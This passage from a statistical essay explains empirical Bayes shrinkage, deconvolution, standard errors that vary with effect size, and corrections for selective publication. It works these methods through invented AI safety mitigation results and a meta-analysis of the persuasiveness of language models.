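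The share of effects that are exactly zero is particularly hard to estimate. If every true effect in a collection were a fifth of a standard error, some positive and some negative, the z-scores would have a standard deviation of 1.02, compared with 1 if every effect were zero. Reliably telling these two cases apart takes nearly 10,000 results. *Deconvolution for an atomic distribution* (2010) presents an estimator for this share that converges as fast as possible under normal noise, but it assumes the remaining effects have a density, which rules out clusters at any other exact value. Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek conclude that finite data cannot distinguish zero effects from small ones, and instead report the probability that the sign is correct.

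The tails are hard to estimate because few results fall there, and each may be there because of noise. In the table, the share of versions that the mitigation makes worse ranges from zero to 5%, depending mainly on the assumed spread and shape. Only one of the eight estimates is negative, and it is within half a standard error of zero.

### Intervals that admit what is unknown

The usual confidence intervals for features of a fitted G allow for random error but not for bias from assuming the wrong shape. Ignatiadis and Wager tested such intervals by simulating 10,000 estimates with a noise standard deviation of 1. They used an exponential-family prior like Efron's, with five spline terms, to calculate nominal 90% intervals for the probability that an effect is positive, given its estimate. The intervals worked well when the true effects formed two narrow clusters at −1.5 and 1.5. But when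 70% of the effects came from a narrow cluster around −0.2 and the rest were spread more widely around zero, the intervals contained the true probability close to 0% of the time.

Adding spline terms generally improved coverage, but with many terms the intervals became very wide, and an analyst with real data wouldn't know how many terms to use. Ignatiadis and Wager's own method starts with an estimate of the feature, finds the largest bias it could have under any G that is in a stated class and consistent with the data, and widens the interval to allow for that bias. The analyst still has to choose the class. In the simulation, Ignatiadis and Wager excluded distributions with very fine detail or with effects much beyond 3 noise standard deviations.

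A related method, which is easier to picture, draws a band around the observed cumulative distribution of the estimates, keeps every G whose predictions stay inside the band, and reports the smallest and largest value of the feature among them. For n results, the 95% band extends √(log 40/(2n)) either way. With 50 results that is 19 percentage points, far more than the 2.2 points separating the two mitigations in the earlier example. Reducing that to 2.2 points would take about 3,800 results.

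Chen and colleagues used such a band on MEDLINE abstracts to estimate what share of studies have at least 80% power. If G is a mixture of normals centred on zero, as in the Cochrane analysis, the share is between 9.1% and 10.8%. Assuming only a single peak at zero widens the interval to 7.7% to 12.5%, and making essentially no assumption about shape widens it to 4.7% to 20.9%. These intervals rest on 247,447 z-scores. Part of their width comes from extrapolating to weaker results, because the researchers used only z-scores above 2.1. The first interval is narrow largely because of the assumed shape, so an analyst with far fewer results should report the answer under more than one assumption about shape.

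### Safety mitigations

No one appears to have published a deconvolution of the effects of AI safety mitigations. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* comes closest, with a plan for a second study that would shrink noisy effects from individual test conditions towards the mean of their family. That would improve the individual estimates, but it would not estimate the distribution of a mitigation's effects across model versions.

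The Cochrane distribution would be a poor substitute in the meantime. It would cut version B's estimate from 4 points to about 2.5, whereas the eight invented results raise it to 4.9. The medical distribution is centred on zero and describes the size of treatment effects relative to the precision of medical trials. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expect some statisticians to reject the idea that even a new medical trial is exchangeable with tens of thousands of others, and a test of a language model has much less in common with those trials.

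A proper analysis would need results for one mitigation, or a class of similar ones, on many model versions, all measuring the same kind of failure on the same scale. Each result would have to include the failure counts with and without the mitigation, so that an outsider could calculate the effect and its standard error. If the evaluator used the same prompts in both conditions, they should also report how many outcomes changed in each direction. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results from both before and after mitigation, and finds that most leading companies do not. The collection would also have to include weak and negative results, and the evaluations should not all depend on one set of prompts or one judge.

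Fifty such results would give a useful estimate of the mean and a rough one of the spread. Estimating the share of versions below a threshold would take hundreds or thousands of results, unless the individual evaluations were much more precise. Making each test larger is the more realistic option, because there will never be thousands of comparable model versions. In Liu and colleagues' malicious-code test of a safety reminder, noise accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the results, so the histogram needs almost no correction. However, it contains only ten models, which limits how well it shows G.

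## What if noisier studies also have different true effects?

Shrinkage moved the estimate for version C from 20 points to 8.9 because its test was small and the other results suggested an average of about 7. This assumes precision independence, meaning the true effect is unrelated to the standard error of the test that measured it. If the mitigation works better on versions with noisy tests, 7 points is the wrong target for version C and 8.9 is too low.

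### Why they may be related in safety evaluations

Effect size and standard error are related partly because the standard error of a failure rate depends on the rate itself. Suppose an evaluator always runs 100 prompts in each condition. On an older model, a mitigation cuts the failure rate from 50% to 30%, an effect of 20 points with a standard error of 6.8. On a newer, safer model, it cuts the rate from 8% to 2%, an effect of 6 points with a standard error of 3.1. The larger effect has the larger standard error, even though both tests use the same number of prompts.

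Cost can also link a study's noise to its true effect. Agentic tests, in which a model works through a task with tools, cost far more per case than single prompts, so evaluators run fewer cases and get noisier results. These tests may also target failures that are harder to prevent. Liu and colleagues' safety reminder reduced failures by an average of 35 points on the malicious-code test, but by only 8 on the much smaller tool-reuse test. Two tests don't establish a pattern, but the noisier one had the smaller effects here, so an analyst can't assume in advance that noisier studies have larger or smaller true effects.

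Researchers may also size a study by the effect they expect. A study has an 80% chance of a significant result if its standard error is the true effect divided by 2.8. An evaluator who expects the failure rate to fall from 50% to 30% needs about 90 prompts per condition, while one who expects a fall to 45% needs about 1,560. Van Zwet and Gelman (2020) argue in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* that this kind of planning, formal or informal, tends to make effects and standard errors similar in order of magnitude. Their argument is weaker for ready-made safety benchmarks, whose builders did not choose the number of items with a particular mitigation in mind.

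### Two assumptions and their results

Ordinary shrinkage assumes that effects are independent of the standard error. Van Zwet and Gelman assume that signal-to-noise ratios are. With normal distributions, the two assumptions are

> effect independent of standard error: θᵢ ~ N(m, t²)
>
> ratio independent of standard error: θᵢ/sᵢ ~ N(0, τ²)

Under the first, noisier results shrink more. Under the second, the rule multiplies every estimate by the same number, because all z-scores are equally noisy:

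> posterior mean = [τ²/(τ² + 1)] yᵢ

The eight invented z-scores have a mean square of 6.18. Noise accounts for 1 of this, which leaves τ² = 5.18 and a multiplier of 0.84. The table compares the results. Its last column shows a variant that estimates the average ratio instead of fixing it at zero.

| Model version | Raw estimate | Standard error | Effect independent | Ratio independent, centred on zero | Ratio independent, mean estimated |
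|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| version A | 12 | 3 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| version B | 4 | 2 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| version C | 20 | 8 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| version D | 7 | 3 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| version E | -2 | 5 | 4.6 | -1.7 | 8.1 |
| version F | 15 | 6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 13.7 |
| version G | 5 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| version H | 9 | 4 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

Version C's estimate nearly doubles, from 8.9 points to 16.8, while version G's falls from 5.6 to 4.2. Under the first assumption, a result of 20 with a standard error of 8 is mostly luck. Under the second, small tests tend to have large true effects, so the result needs little correction. Version C's 95% interval also widens, from 3.2–14.6 to 2.4–31.1.

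As with the Cochrane distribution, centring on zero is hard to defend for mitigation effects because their sign is not arbitrary. Van Zwet and Gelman centre on zero because they want conclusions that don't change if an analyst switches the unit of measurement or reverses the sign of the comparison. They prove that this requires a ratio independent of the standard error and symmetric around zero. The requirement makes sense for a default prior that must work for any study of any outcome, but not for eight results on the same scale.

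The estimated average ratio is 2.2, so the last column moves each result towards 2.2 times its own standard error. That target is 17.7 points for version C, 4.4 for version G and 11 for version E. Version E's test found slightly more unsafe behaviour with the mitigation, yet its estimate becomes a reduction of 8.1 points. With each model's best-fitting values, the eight results are about five times as probable under the variant as under ordinary shrinkage, and about 100 times as probable under ordinary shrinkage as under the zero-centred model. The factor of 100 is a good reason to reject the zero-centred model, but the factor of five is weak evidence for the variant.

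A constant multiplier also has the odd effect of shrinking very precise estimates by the same proportion as noisy ones. If the developer retested version C on a million prompts and got 20 points again, the rule would still give 16.8. Van Zwet and Gelman address this by using a distribution of ratios with heavier tails, so that very large z-scores hardly shrink. They fit a mixture of two normal curves to the results of a whole field, choosing collections in which they expect little selection. Their mixture for 86 psychology replications would reduce version C's 20 points to about 14, and their mixture for 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 drug trials would reduce it to about 17.

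An analyst who keeps only the z-scores, as in the Cochrane analysis, loses any extra information in the standard errors. In one example from Gang and Banerjee (2023), *Large-Scale Multiple Testing of Composite Null Hypotheses Under Heteroskedasticity*, 90% of the true effects are zero and the rest equal the standard error to the power of 1.5. The analyst wants to flag positive effects, with false alarms making up at most 10% of the results flagged. With z-scores alone, the best rule flags everything above 3.27. If the analyst also uses the standard errors, the best z-score threshold ranges from about 5.6 for the most precise results to 2.9 for the noisiest, and the analyst finds more of the real effects. The paper also shows that methods that wrongly assume true effects are independent of standard errors can produce more false alarms than the analyst intended.

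They describe a compromise in Stephens's method for single-peaked distributions, which assumes that the effect divided by sᶜ is independent of s. Setting c to 0 gives the first assumption, and setting it to 1 gives the second. But a single number, c, still has to describe the whole relationship between the effects and s. In another of their examples, both very good and very bad restaurants attract many reviews on a rating app, so the precise ratings are more spread out than the noisy ones, but not higher or lower on average.

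### Estimating the relationship

Chen (2024), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, a paper that later appeared in Econometrica's *Volume 94, Issue 2* (2026), estimates the relationship from the data. The method is called CLOSE, for conditional location-scale empirical Bayes. It lets both the average and the spread of true effects change with the standard error:

> θᵢ = m(sᵢ) + t(sᵢ) × uᵢ

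Here m(s) is the average true effect among results with standard error s, and t(s) is the standard deviation of those effects. The term uᵢ is the version's position relative to others with the same standard error, and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. CLOSE assumes that u has the same distribution at every standard error. If m and t are constant, this is the ordinary model. If both are proportional to s, the signal-to-noise ratio is independent of the standard error.

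The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the two curves. The noise averages out to zero, so a smooth regression of the estimates on their standard errors gives m(s). A second regression, of the squared distances from that curve, gives the total variance at each s, and subtracting s² leaves t²(s).
2. Standardise each result as (yᵢ − m(sᵢ))/t(sᵢ), which has a standard error of sᵢ/t(sᵢ). The true effects on this new scale are independent of the standard errors.
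3. Deconvolve the standardised results to estimate the distribution of u. Chen recommends nonparametric maximum likelihood.
4. Calculate the posterior mean of each uᵢ, multiply it by t(sᵢ) and add m(sᵢ).

If u is normal, the last two steps reduce to the usual shrinkage rule, with a target and a spread that depend on the standard error:

> estimate = m(sᵢ) + [t²(sᵢ)/(t²(sᵢ) + sᵢ²)](yᵢ − m(sᵢ))

The subtraction in the first step sometimes gives a negative variance, which Chen's software replaces with a small positive one. Fitting the curves also introduces some error. If the curves have two smooth derivatives, the excess squared error falls at a rate close to 1/n^0.8, and Chen proves that no method can do much better. Under precision independence, the rate is nearly 1/n.

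If the distribution of u does change with the standard error, CLOSE has only a weak guarantee. Given the right curves, its worst-case error stays within a fixed multiple of the best achievable. Ordinary shrinkage does not meet this standard, but Chen cautions that estimating every true effect as m(s), ignoring the result itself, would.

Eight results are too few to fit a smooth curve, but we can fit a straight line. Kou and Yang suggest that in small collections it may be better to fit the line with a fixed regression rule and then estimate only the amount of shrinkage. With t kept at 3.1 points, the fitted effect in the invented data rises by 1.6 points for each extra point of standard error (interval -0.6 to 3.8). The target for version C rises from 7.2 points to 14.9, and its estimate becomes 15.5. Version G's estimate is 5.1. The data are compatible with no relationship between effect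 and standard error, and also with one strong enough to leave version C's result almost uncorrected.

### Economic mobility

Chen tested CLOSE on the Opportunity Atlas, a public data set on how children from each US Census tract (a small residential area) fared as adults. One measure is the chance that a Black child from a relatively poor family reaches the top fifth of incomes. Tracts with many low-income Black households have larger samples and so more precise estimates. These tracts also tend to be poorer and offer less mobility, so tracts with noisy estimates have higher true mobility on average. Ordinary shrinkage pulls the noisy estimates down towards the overall mean, which is a serious error if the aim is to find high-mobility tracts.

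In a simulation based on 15 such measures, Chen calculated how much of the possible reduction in squared error each method achieved. Raw estimates score 0%, and a method that uses the true distribution scores 100%. In the paper's later version, Chen reports that CLOSE achieved over 90%, while conventional methods achieved 70% on average and 50% for some measures.

The 2024 version also gives results for methods that used only the tracts' estimates and standard errors. The median was 30% for ordinary normal shrinkage and 87% for CLOSE. On one measure, ordinary shrinkage scored -160%, far worse than not shrinking. This can happen because the precise tracts dominate a precision-weighted mean, which is then a poor target for the others. A simpler form of CLOSE that assumes u is normal had a median of 86%, so nearly all the improvement came from the two curves. That is encouraging for small collections,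 which are too small to estimate the distribution's shape in detail.

A simulation has known true values, but real data do not. For the real estimates, Chen used the coupled bootstrap, a technique from Oliveira and colleagues that makes two copies of each estimate:

> first copy = y + √ω × sW
>
> second copy = y − sW/√ω

W is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Because one copy adds the noise and the other subtracts it, the errors in the two copies are independent, as if they came from separate samples. Setting ω to 1/9 is like using 90% of the raw data for estimation and 10% for checking. The analyst applies each method to the first copies, scores it against the second copies, and averages the scores over many draws of W. This requires only published estimates, correct standard errors and normal noise, so outsiders could use it on safety results. With only eight results, the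 check would be too noisy to be useful, since version C's second copy would have a standard error of 25 points.

Chen's test imitated a Seattle programme that helped low-income families move to tracts with estimated mobility in the top third. Each method was used to select the top third of tracts in each of the 20 largest US commuting zones. Across the 15 measures, the median gain from replacing ordinary shrinkage with CLOSE was 2.6 times the gain from replacing raw estimates with ordinary shrinkage. In the 2024 version, the tracts selected by CLOSE for Black men had average adult incomes 0.8 percentile ranks higher than those selected by ordinary shrinkage, worth about $800 a year. On three measures, ordinary shrinkage selected worse tracts than the raw estimates did. But on the measure the Seattle programme used, which combines all groups, CLOSE made almost no difference after the methods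 adjusted for other tract characteristics.

### Standard errors that are themselves estimates

All the methods so far treat the standard error as known. If an evaluator scores ten agentic runs on a continuous scale and calculates the standard error from their spread, it will typically be off by about 24%, so a reported standard error of 8 could easily be 6 or 10 in truth. With 100 runs, the typical error is about 7%. Chen argues that in large samples this error is negligible compared with the error in the estimate itself, but that argument doesn't cover a sample of ten runs.

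Ho (2026) treats each unit's noise variance as unknown and lets it depend on the unit's true mean in any way. Suppose each unit has J observations, with average y and a sample variance, and let V be the noise variance one should expect given both. Ho's extension of Tweedie's formula is

> posterior mean = y + (V/J) × (slope of log f at y) + (1/J) × (slope of V at y)

where f is the density of averages among units with the same sample variance. The first two terms are the original formula with V/J in place of s². The third is new, and it matters when units with higher averages also tend to be noisier. V can be calculated from the observable densities, so the analyst does not have to recover the joint distribution of means and variances. In simulations and an application to teachers' effects on test scores, Ho found that treating sample variances as the true ones can be substantially worse.

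Ho's formula assumes normally distributed individual scores, so it might suit graded agentic tasks but not safe-or-unsafe answers, for which the binomial model is better. It also assumes that units have the same number of observations, or that the number is unrelated to their means and variances. Chen's method allows sample size to be related to the true effect but, unlike Ho's, takes the noise as known. Neither method would fully suit a collection of small agentic tests of different sizes, where the noise is uncertain and sample size may be related to the true effect.

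Other recent methods differ mainly in whether they assume that means and variances are independent. *Empirical Bayes Method for Large-Scale Multiple Testing with Heteroscedastic Errors* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) keeps that assumption but drops the usual restrictions on the shapes of the two distributions. *Nonparametric f-Modeling for Empirical Bayes Inference with Unequal and Unknown Variances* (Zhao and Sugaasawa, 2026) allows any dependence and recovers each unit's full posterior distribution from the joint density of estimates and sample variances. Estimating that two-dimensional density requires a large collection of estimates, and there are not yet enough AI safety evaluations to provide one.

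### Real differences or missing results?

A funnel plot is a common way to look for a relationship between effects and standard errors. It shows each estimate on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise results at the top. If effects are independent of standard errors and no results are missing, the points form a symmetrical funnel that widens towards the bottom. The invented data lean to the right towards the bottom, with estimates of 4 and 5 for the two most precise results and 20 and 15 for the two noisiest.

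Noisier tests may show larger reductions because the mitigation really works better on the versions they cover, or because developers withheld noisy tests with weak results. Suppose the true effect is 6 points on every version and developers publish only statistically significant reductions. Published results would average 6.5 points for tests with a standard error of 2, and 19.6 for tests with a standard error of 8. The plot would lean the same way if developers published everything and the true effects averaged 6.5 points on the versions with precise tests and 19.6 on those with noisy tests.

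In a large enough collection, a strict cutoff would leave a visible edge at a z-score of 1.96, which normal noise cannot produce. Gradual selection need not leave any trace. Suppose the chance of publication is proportional to exp(cy), so that it rises by the same percentage with each extra point of estimated reduction. If the true effect is θ, the published results follow

> N(θ + cs², s²)

which is exactly the distribution that fully published results would have if the true effect were θ + cs². With θ at 6 and c at 0.1, results with a standard error of 2 centre on 6.4 points and those with a standard error of 8 centre on 12.4. (A probability can't exceed 100%, so the match holds only over the range where the chance of publication stays below that.) No analysis of the published estimates and standard errors alone can separate the two explanations, however many results there are.

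CLOSE can't correct for this bias, because it would fit the curve θ + cs² and treat the bias as a real difference. The problem is less serious for the Opportunity Atlas, which covers tracts systematically instead of reporting only the impressive ones. For a collection of safety announcements, the direction in which to correct version C's estimate depends on whether the relationship between noise and effect size is real. If it is, the fitted line raises the estimate from 8.9 points to 15.5. If the relationship comes from missing results, even 8.9 is probably too high, because selection has inflated both version C's result and the average its estimate is shrunk towards.

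The model with an average ratio of 2.2 fits better, but the same doubt applies to that fit. Most of the z-scores are just above 1.96, perhaps because researchers chose how large to make their tests based on the effects they expected, or because developers withheld weaker results.

Separating the explanations requires information that isn't in the plot. The analyst could check whether the lean disappears after adjusting for each version's failure rate before the mitigation, which would point to the arithmetic relationship. A registry would show whether small tests with weak results are missing. The developer could also retest the noisiest versions, C, F and E, with samples large enough to reduce their standard errors to 2 points, and publish the results whatever they are. If the mitigation really works better on those versions, the new estimates should stay well above those for versions B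 and G.

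## How does selective publication distort the pool, and what can correct it?

Suppose the developer in the invented example never publishes the result for version E, the one test in which unsafe behaviour rose. Pooling the other seven results raises the mean effect from 7.2 points to 7.8 and lowers t, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects, from 3.1 to 2.7. The standard error of the mean also falls, from 1.67 to 1.62, although there is less evidence. A reader's best guess for version E would be 7.8 points, compared with 4.6 if its result were published.

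Shrinkage does not remove this bias, because it pulls each estimate towards a mean that the same selection has inflated. When E is missing, none of the other seven shrunken estimates falls, and those for versions B and G rise by about 0.4 points.

Stricter selection biases the estimates more. Suppose the true effect is 6 points on every version, every test has a standard error of 4, and developers publish only reductions with a z-score above 1.96. About a third of the results are published, and they average 10.4 points with a standard deviation of only 2.1, about half of what noise alone should produce. The usual methods therefore estimate t as zero and shrink every result to about 10.4, more than 4 points above the true effect.

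### Selection corrupts the prior

If the analyst already knew G, the distribution of true effects, selection would do no harm to the estimate for a single version. Write p(z) for the chance that a result with z-score z appears in public. Bayes' theorem gives

> density of θ given a published y ∝ g(θ) × φ_s(y − θ) × p(y/s)

where g is the density of G and φ_s is the normal curve of the noise. The last factor does not contain θ, so it cancels. The developer decides whether to publish after seeing the estimate of 20 points, not the true effect behind it. Among all versions that scored 20 in a test of that size, the published ones are therefore a fair sample. Chen and colleagues build on this result, which they trace to Dawid and Senn. The damage comes earlier, when the analyst has to learn G from the results that developers chose to release.

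The argument assumes that a developer runs one evaluation and either publishes the result or drops it. A developer might instead rerun the same evaluation until the result is significant, which takes little effort when a test is only a batch of prompts. The analyst then has to divide the likelihood by the chance that a single run would reach significance, and that chance depends on θ. If G is normal with a mean of 7.2 points and a standard deviation of 3.1, version C's estimate falls from 8.9 points to 7.2, the mean of G. A version with a true effect of 7.2 would eventually produce a significant result, and its significant results would average about 20 points, so an announcement of 20 contains almost no information about the true effect.

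### Modelling the chance of publication

Selection models estimate p(z) and G together. For tests with standard error s, let f be the density of all estimates, published or not. The published estimates then have the density

> p(y/s) f(y) / ∫ p(u/s) f(u) du

Hedges proposed in 1992 that p, the probability of publication, should be a step function, constant between known cut-offs such as 1.96. If G, the distribution of true effects, is normal and there is one cut-off, the analyst must estimate the mean effect, the spread of effects, and how likely a result below the cut-off is to be published relative to one above it.

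We can estimate only how likely developers are to publish strong results relative to weak ones from the published data. If they publish half of their strong results and 5% of their weak ones, the published record has the same mix of strong and weak results as if they had published all of the strong results and 10% of the weak ones. The bias is also the same, so correcting it doesn't require the absolute publication rates.

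Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, prove that systematic replications are one of two kinds of data that can identify p(z), the probability of publishing a result with z-statistic z, without assuming its shape. If a replication has the same size as the original study, the two results are interchangeable before selection for publication. Without that selection, pairs in which only the original is significant should be as common as pairs in which only the replication is. If a published collection has 50 pairs of the first kind and 5 of the second, journals were a tenth as likely to publish insignificant results as significant ones. This inference requires replicators to report whatever they find. Andrews and Kasy extend the method to replications that are larger or smaller than the original. For safety mitigations, an outside body could rerun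 a set of published evaluations on fresh prompts and release every result.

The other kind of data is a collection of studies with different standard errors. If true effects are unrelated to precision and no studies are missing, the results of noisy studies look like those of precise studies with extra noise added, so they have the same average but a wider spread. Selection on the z-score breaks this pattern, because a noisy study needs a larger estimate to reach 1.96. We can estimate p(z) from how the pattern breaks. This takes much less work than running replications, but it depends entirely on true effects being unrelated to precision, which is doubtful for safety evaluations.

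Andrews and Kasy compared the two approaches on 18 laboratory experiments in economics that another team had replicated. Using the replications, they estimated that insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to appear in the sample as significant ones. Using only the original estimates and standard errors, they estimated 3.8%. After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with 2 before. The 2.9% reflects the replication team's choices as well as journals' decisions, because the team chose the most important significant finding from each paper.

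Their results for other fields differ widely:

| Collection | Chance that a non-significant result appears, relative to a significant one | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 73 psychology experiments | 0.9% if also short of the 10% level, 20.5% if between the 10% and 5% levels | intervals that exclude zero fall from 62 to 28 |
| about 1,000 estimates of how minimum wages affect employment | about 30%, compared with significant job losses | average effect falls by more than half, from 0.041 to 0.018 |
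| 22 estimates of how deworming affects children's weight | 251%, with a standard error of 187 points | no firm conclusion |

The deworming estimate suggests that weak results were more likely to be published than strong ones, but its standard error is so large that the opposite could be true. A collection of safety results would probably be no larger than the collection of deworming studies.

A model in which the chance of publication jumps at a z-score of 1.96 may also describe AI developers badly. Many of them publish no standard errors, and a developer who never calculates a z-score can't select on it. Developers may instead publish when the reduction is large in percentage points, or when the remaining failure rate looks low. An analyst can build either rule into the model, but the proof for studies of differing precision assumes that selection depends on the z-score.

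### A selection model for the eight results

To try the model on the invented data, suppose G is normal, t stays at 3.1 points, and p(z) has one step at 1.96. Eight results are too few to estimate the height of the step with any confidence, so the table covers several possible heights. For each one, it gives the best-fitting mean of G and the resulting shrunken estimates.

| Relative chance that a result with z below 1.96 appears | Mean of G | Version A | Version B | Version C |
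|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 7.2 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

If developers publish weak results a tenth as often as strong ones, the mean effect is about half the simple pooled estimate. A regulator who requires an average reduction of 6 points would accept the mitigation based on the second row and reject it based on the third. The estimates for versions A and B change less than the mean because they depend more on those versions' own precise results.

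Once the analyst has corrected G, ordinary shrinkage is enough, and correcting each estimate for selection again would count the same bias twice.

The eight results are about 120 times as probable under the 10% rule as under no selection, because seven of the z-scores exceed 1.96, most of them only narrowly. In a real collection, this would be a serious warning sign of selective publication, but only if precision independence holds.

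### Correcting one result at a time

Sometimes there is no pool, only a single announcement and a guess about the publisher's habits. Andrews and Kasy provide a correction for this case that doesn't involve G. For a given true effect, the published results have the density

> p(y/s) φ_s(y − θ) / (average of p when the true effect is θ)

The corrected estimate is the value of θ for which a published result would fall below the observed one half the time. This estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is too high as often as it is too low. Replacing one half with 2.5% and 97.5% gives the ends of a 95% interval.

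The next table applies this correction to each invented result separately. It assumes that developers publish every significant reduction and either a tenth or none of the other results.

| Model version | Raw estimate | z-score | Corrected, a tenth published | Corrected, none published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| version A | 12 | 4.0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| version B | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | -31 |
| version C | 20 | 2.5 | 14.6 | 12.3 |
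| version D | 7 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| version E | -2 | -0.4 | -2.4 | impossible |
| version F | 15 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 9.2 |
| version G | 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| version H | 9 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Version A's estimate hardly changes, since a result four standard errors from zero would almost certainly have been published anyway. Andrews and Kasy suggest a similar rule of thumb: accepting results near zero or with z-scores above about 4 as reported, and adjusting those near 2 downwards. If developers publish a tenth of their weak results, the correction lowers version G's estimate from 5 points to 3.7 and version B's from 4 to 1.4. The corrected intervals run from -0.5 to 8.7 for G and from -1.6 to 6.2 for B, so neither result is clearly above zero any more.

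The figure of -31 for version B would mean that the mitigation raised unsafe behaviour by 31 points, which is absurd for a test that measured a reduction of 4. The figure is so extreme because B's estimate of 4 is only 0.08 points above the significance cut-off of 3.92. If the true effect were 4 and only results above the cut-off were published, half of the published results would exceed 5.3. For half of them to fall between 3.92 and 4, as the formula requires, the true effect has to be far below zero. A version with such an effect would almost never produce a publishable result, but the formula takes publication as given and doesn't account for how unlikely it was.

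B's corrected figure of -31 isn't evidence that the mitigation does harm, because a result that barely passes gives very little information about the size of the effect when publishers suppress all weaker ones. The correction also becomes extremely sensitive to small details. If B's estimate had been 4.2 instead of 4.0, the corrected figure would be about -5. If developers also published every significant increase in unsafe behaviour, it would be 0.1, because a large negative effect would then show up as a published failure. Andrews and Kasy's proof for normal noise requires every result to have some chance of publication, and even a one-in-ten chance is enough to give B a sensible estimate.

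The correction removes the bias from selection but uses nothing from the other versions, including their evidence that effects of 14 points are rare. It therefore leaves version C at 14.6 points, compared with 5.7 from the pooled model with the same publication rule.

Andrews and Kasy warn against turning such corrections into a stricter standard for publication. If journals required larger z-scores, selection would move to the new threshold, and readers would need a new correction.

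### Learning from significant results alone

The z-scores that Chen and colleagues took from MEDLINE abstracts have a large gap between -1.96 and 1.96, a sign of severe selection, so they used only those above 2.1 in absolute value. They assumed that in this range, a study's chance of appearing does not depend on the size of its z-score. Many of these studies can be missing under this assumption, as long as the same share is missing at every size.

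The analyst can then use the significant results to estimate how many are missing. Because of noise, studies with the same signal-to-noise ratio have different z-scores, some above 2.1 and some below. The analyst can work out which mixture of ratios produced the shape of the histogram above 2.1, and therefore how many results should lie below. Chen and colleagues prove that the histogram above 2.1 determines the distribution of the ratios' absolute sizes. They ignore signs because an abstract may report a benefit as either a positive or a negative number.

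This method shrinks the z-score of -2.22 in the hazard-ratio example to about -1.4. The original result still has at least a 90.7% probability of having the right sign. Both figures assume that the distribution of ratios has a single peak at zero.

Under the same assumption, a significant result was between 11 and 21 times as likely to appear in an abstract as a non-significant one. With almost no assumption about shape, the range widens to between 7 and 25 times. Part of this gap reflects something milder than suppression, since researchers may report a weak result in the body of a paper but leave it out of the abstract.

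Reporting only the best of several results breaks the assumption that the chance of being reported is constant above the cut-off. Suppose a team tests 20 changes that do nothing and reports only the one with the largest z-score, ignoring sign. A z-score of 2.1 has about a 50% chance of being the largest of the 20, while a z-score of 3 has about a 95% chance. Large z-scores are therefore over-represented even above the cut-off, so the method overestimates the true effects and shrinks the estimates too little. An AI developer who tries a mitigation on 20 benchmarks and announces only the most impressive reduction would cause the same error, and the announcement might not show that the other benchmarks were tried.

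Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off of 2.1 instead of the usual 1.96 because researchers who adjust an analysis until it barely passes create an excess of results just above 1.96. The higher cut-off avoids some of them. The model assumes that the chance of publication doesn't depend on the direction of the effect, but developers have an obvious reason to treat a significant rise in unsafe behaviour differently from a significant fall.

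Discarding weak results makes estimates much less precise. Chen and colleagues measured this effect on 23,551 trials from the Cochrane Database, where selection seems to be mild. Only 6,119 had z-scores above 2.1, and analyzing these alone typically gave much wider intervals than analyzing the full set. The intervals were also wider than those from a random 6,119 trials, because the analyst has to extrapolate into the region with no data.

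### Funnel tests

The older methods look for the lopsided funnel plot that missing results leave behind. Egger's test, the most common of them, fits a straight line to the z-scores:

> z = a + b × (1/s)

If no results are missing and effects are unrelated to precision, the line passes through the origin. An intercept a that clearly differs from zero indicates that noisy studies report systematically different effects. This can happen because results are missing or because the noisy studies' true effects differ.

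For the eight invented results, a is 1.7 with a standard error of 1.1, and the p-value is about 0.18. Removing version E lowers the p-value to about 0.01, so whether the test finds anything depends on that one result.

Some analysts also use b as a corrected mean, since it is the fitted effect for a study with no noise. In the invented data, b is 1.7 points with a standard error of 3.4. Andrews and Kasy point out that selection does not produce a straight-line relationship, so b is generally a biased estimate of the true mean. A funnel test can also miss substantial selection. In their minimum-wage data, the regression was consistent with no selection, although the step-function model estimated that weak results were only about 30% as likely to appear.

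Trim-and-fill tries to correct asymmetry in a funnel plot. It removes the most extreme results from the fuller side until the plot looks symmetrical, recalculates the centre, then puts the removed results back and adds an invented mirror image of each. The number of added results estimates how many are missing. The method assumes that the complete funnel would be symmetrical and that the missing results are the most extreme ones on one side, but a publisher who selects on statistical significance removes results in a different pattern.

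Egger's test and trim-and-fill disagree in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). The paper combines 12 estimates from 7 studies, with 17,422 participants in total, to compare the persuasiveness of messages from language models and from people. The average difference was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from -0.05 to 0.09. The literature search ended in May 2025, so this average is weak evidence about how persuasive current models are. Egger's test gave a p-value of 0.018, which suggests that small studies report different effects from large ones, but trim-and-fill added no studies.

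Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low. They attribute the Egger result to the small number of studies and to real differences between them, which account for about 76% of the variation in the estimates. They also point to one small study with an unusually large effect, in which the model received personal information about the people it was trying to persuade. That explanation is plausible, but studies could still be missing. With 12 estimates, trim-and-fill could easily fail to detect several missing studies, and one unusual study could produce the Egger result.

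The funnel plot also cannot show which direction selection would take in this field. Journal editors might welcome a finding that AI out-persuades people, or one that it fails to. If both kinds of striking result were more likely to appear than dull ones, the middle of the funnel could be empty while the plot stayed symmetrical. Neither test measures the gap left by the four studies that Hölbling and colleagues had to exclude because they could not obtain the necessary statistics, even after writing to the researchers. Those studies could have added substantially to a collection of seven.

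### P-curve and z-curve

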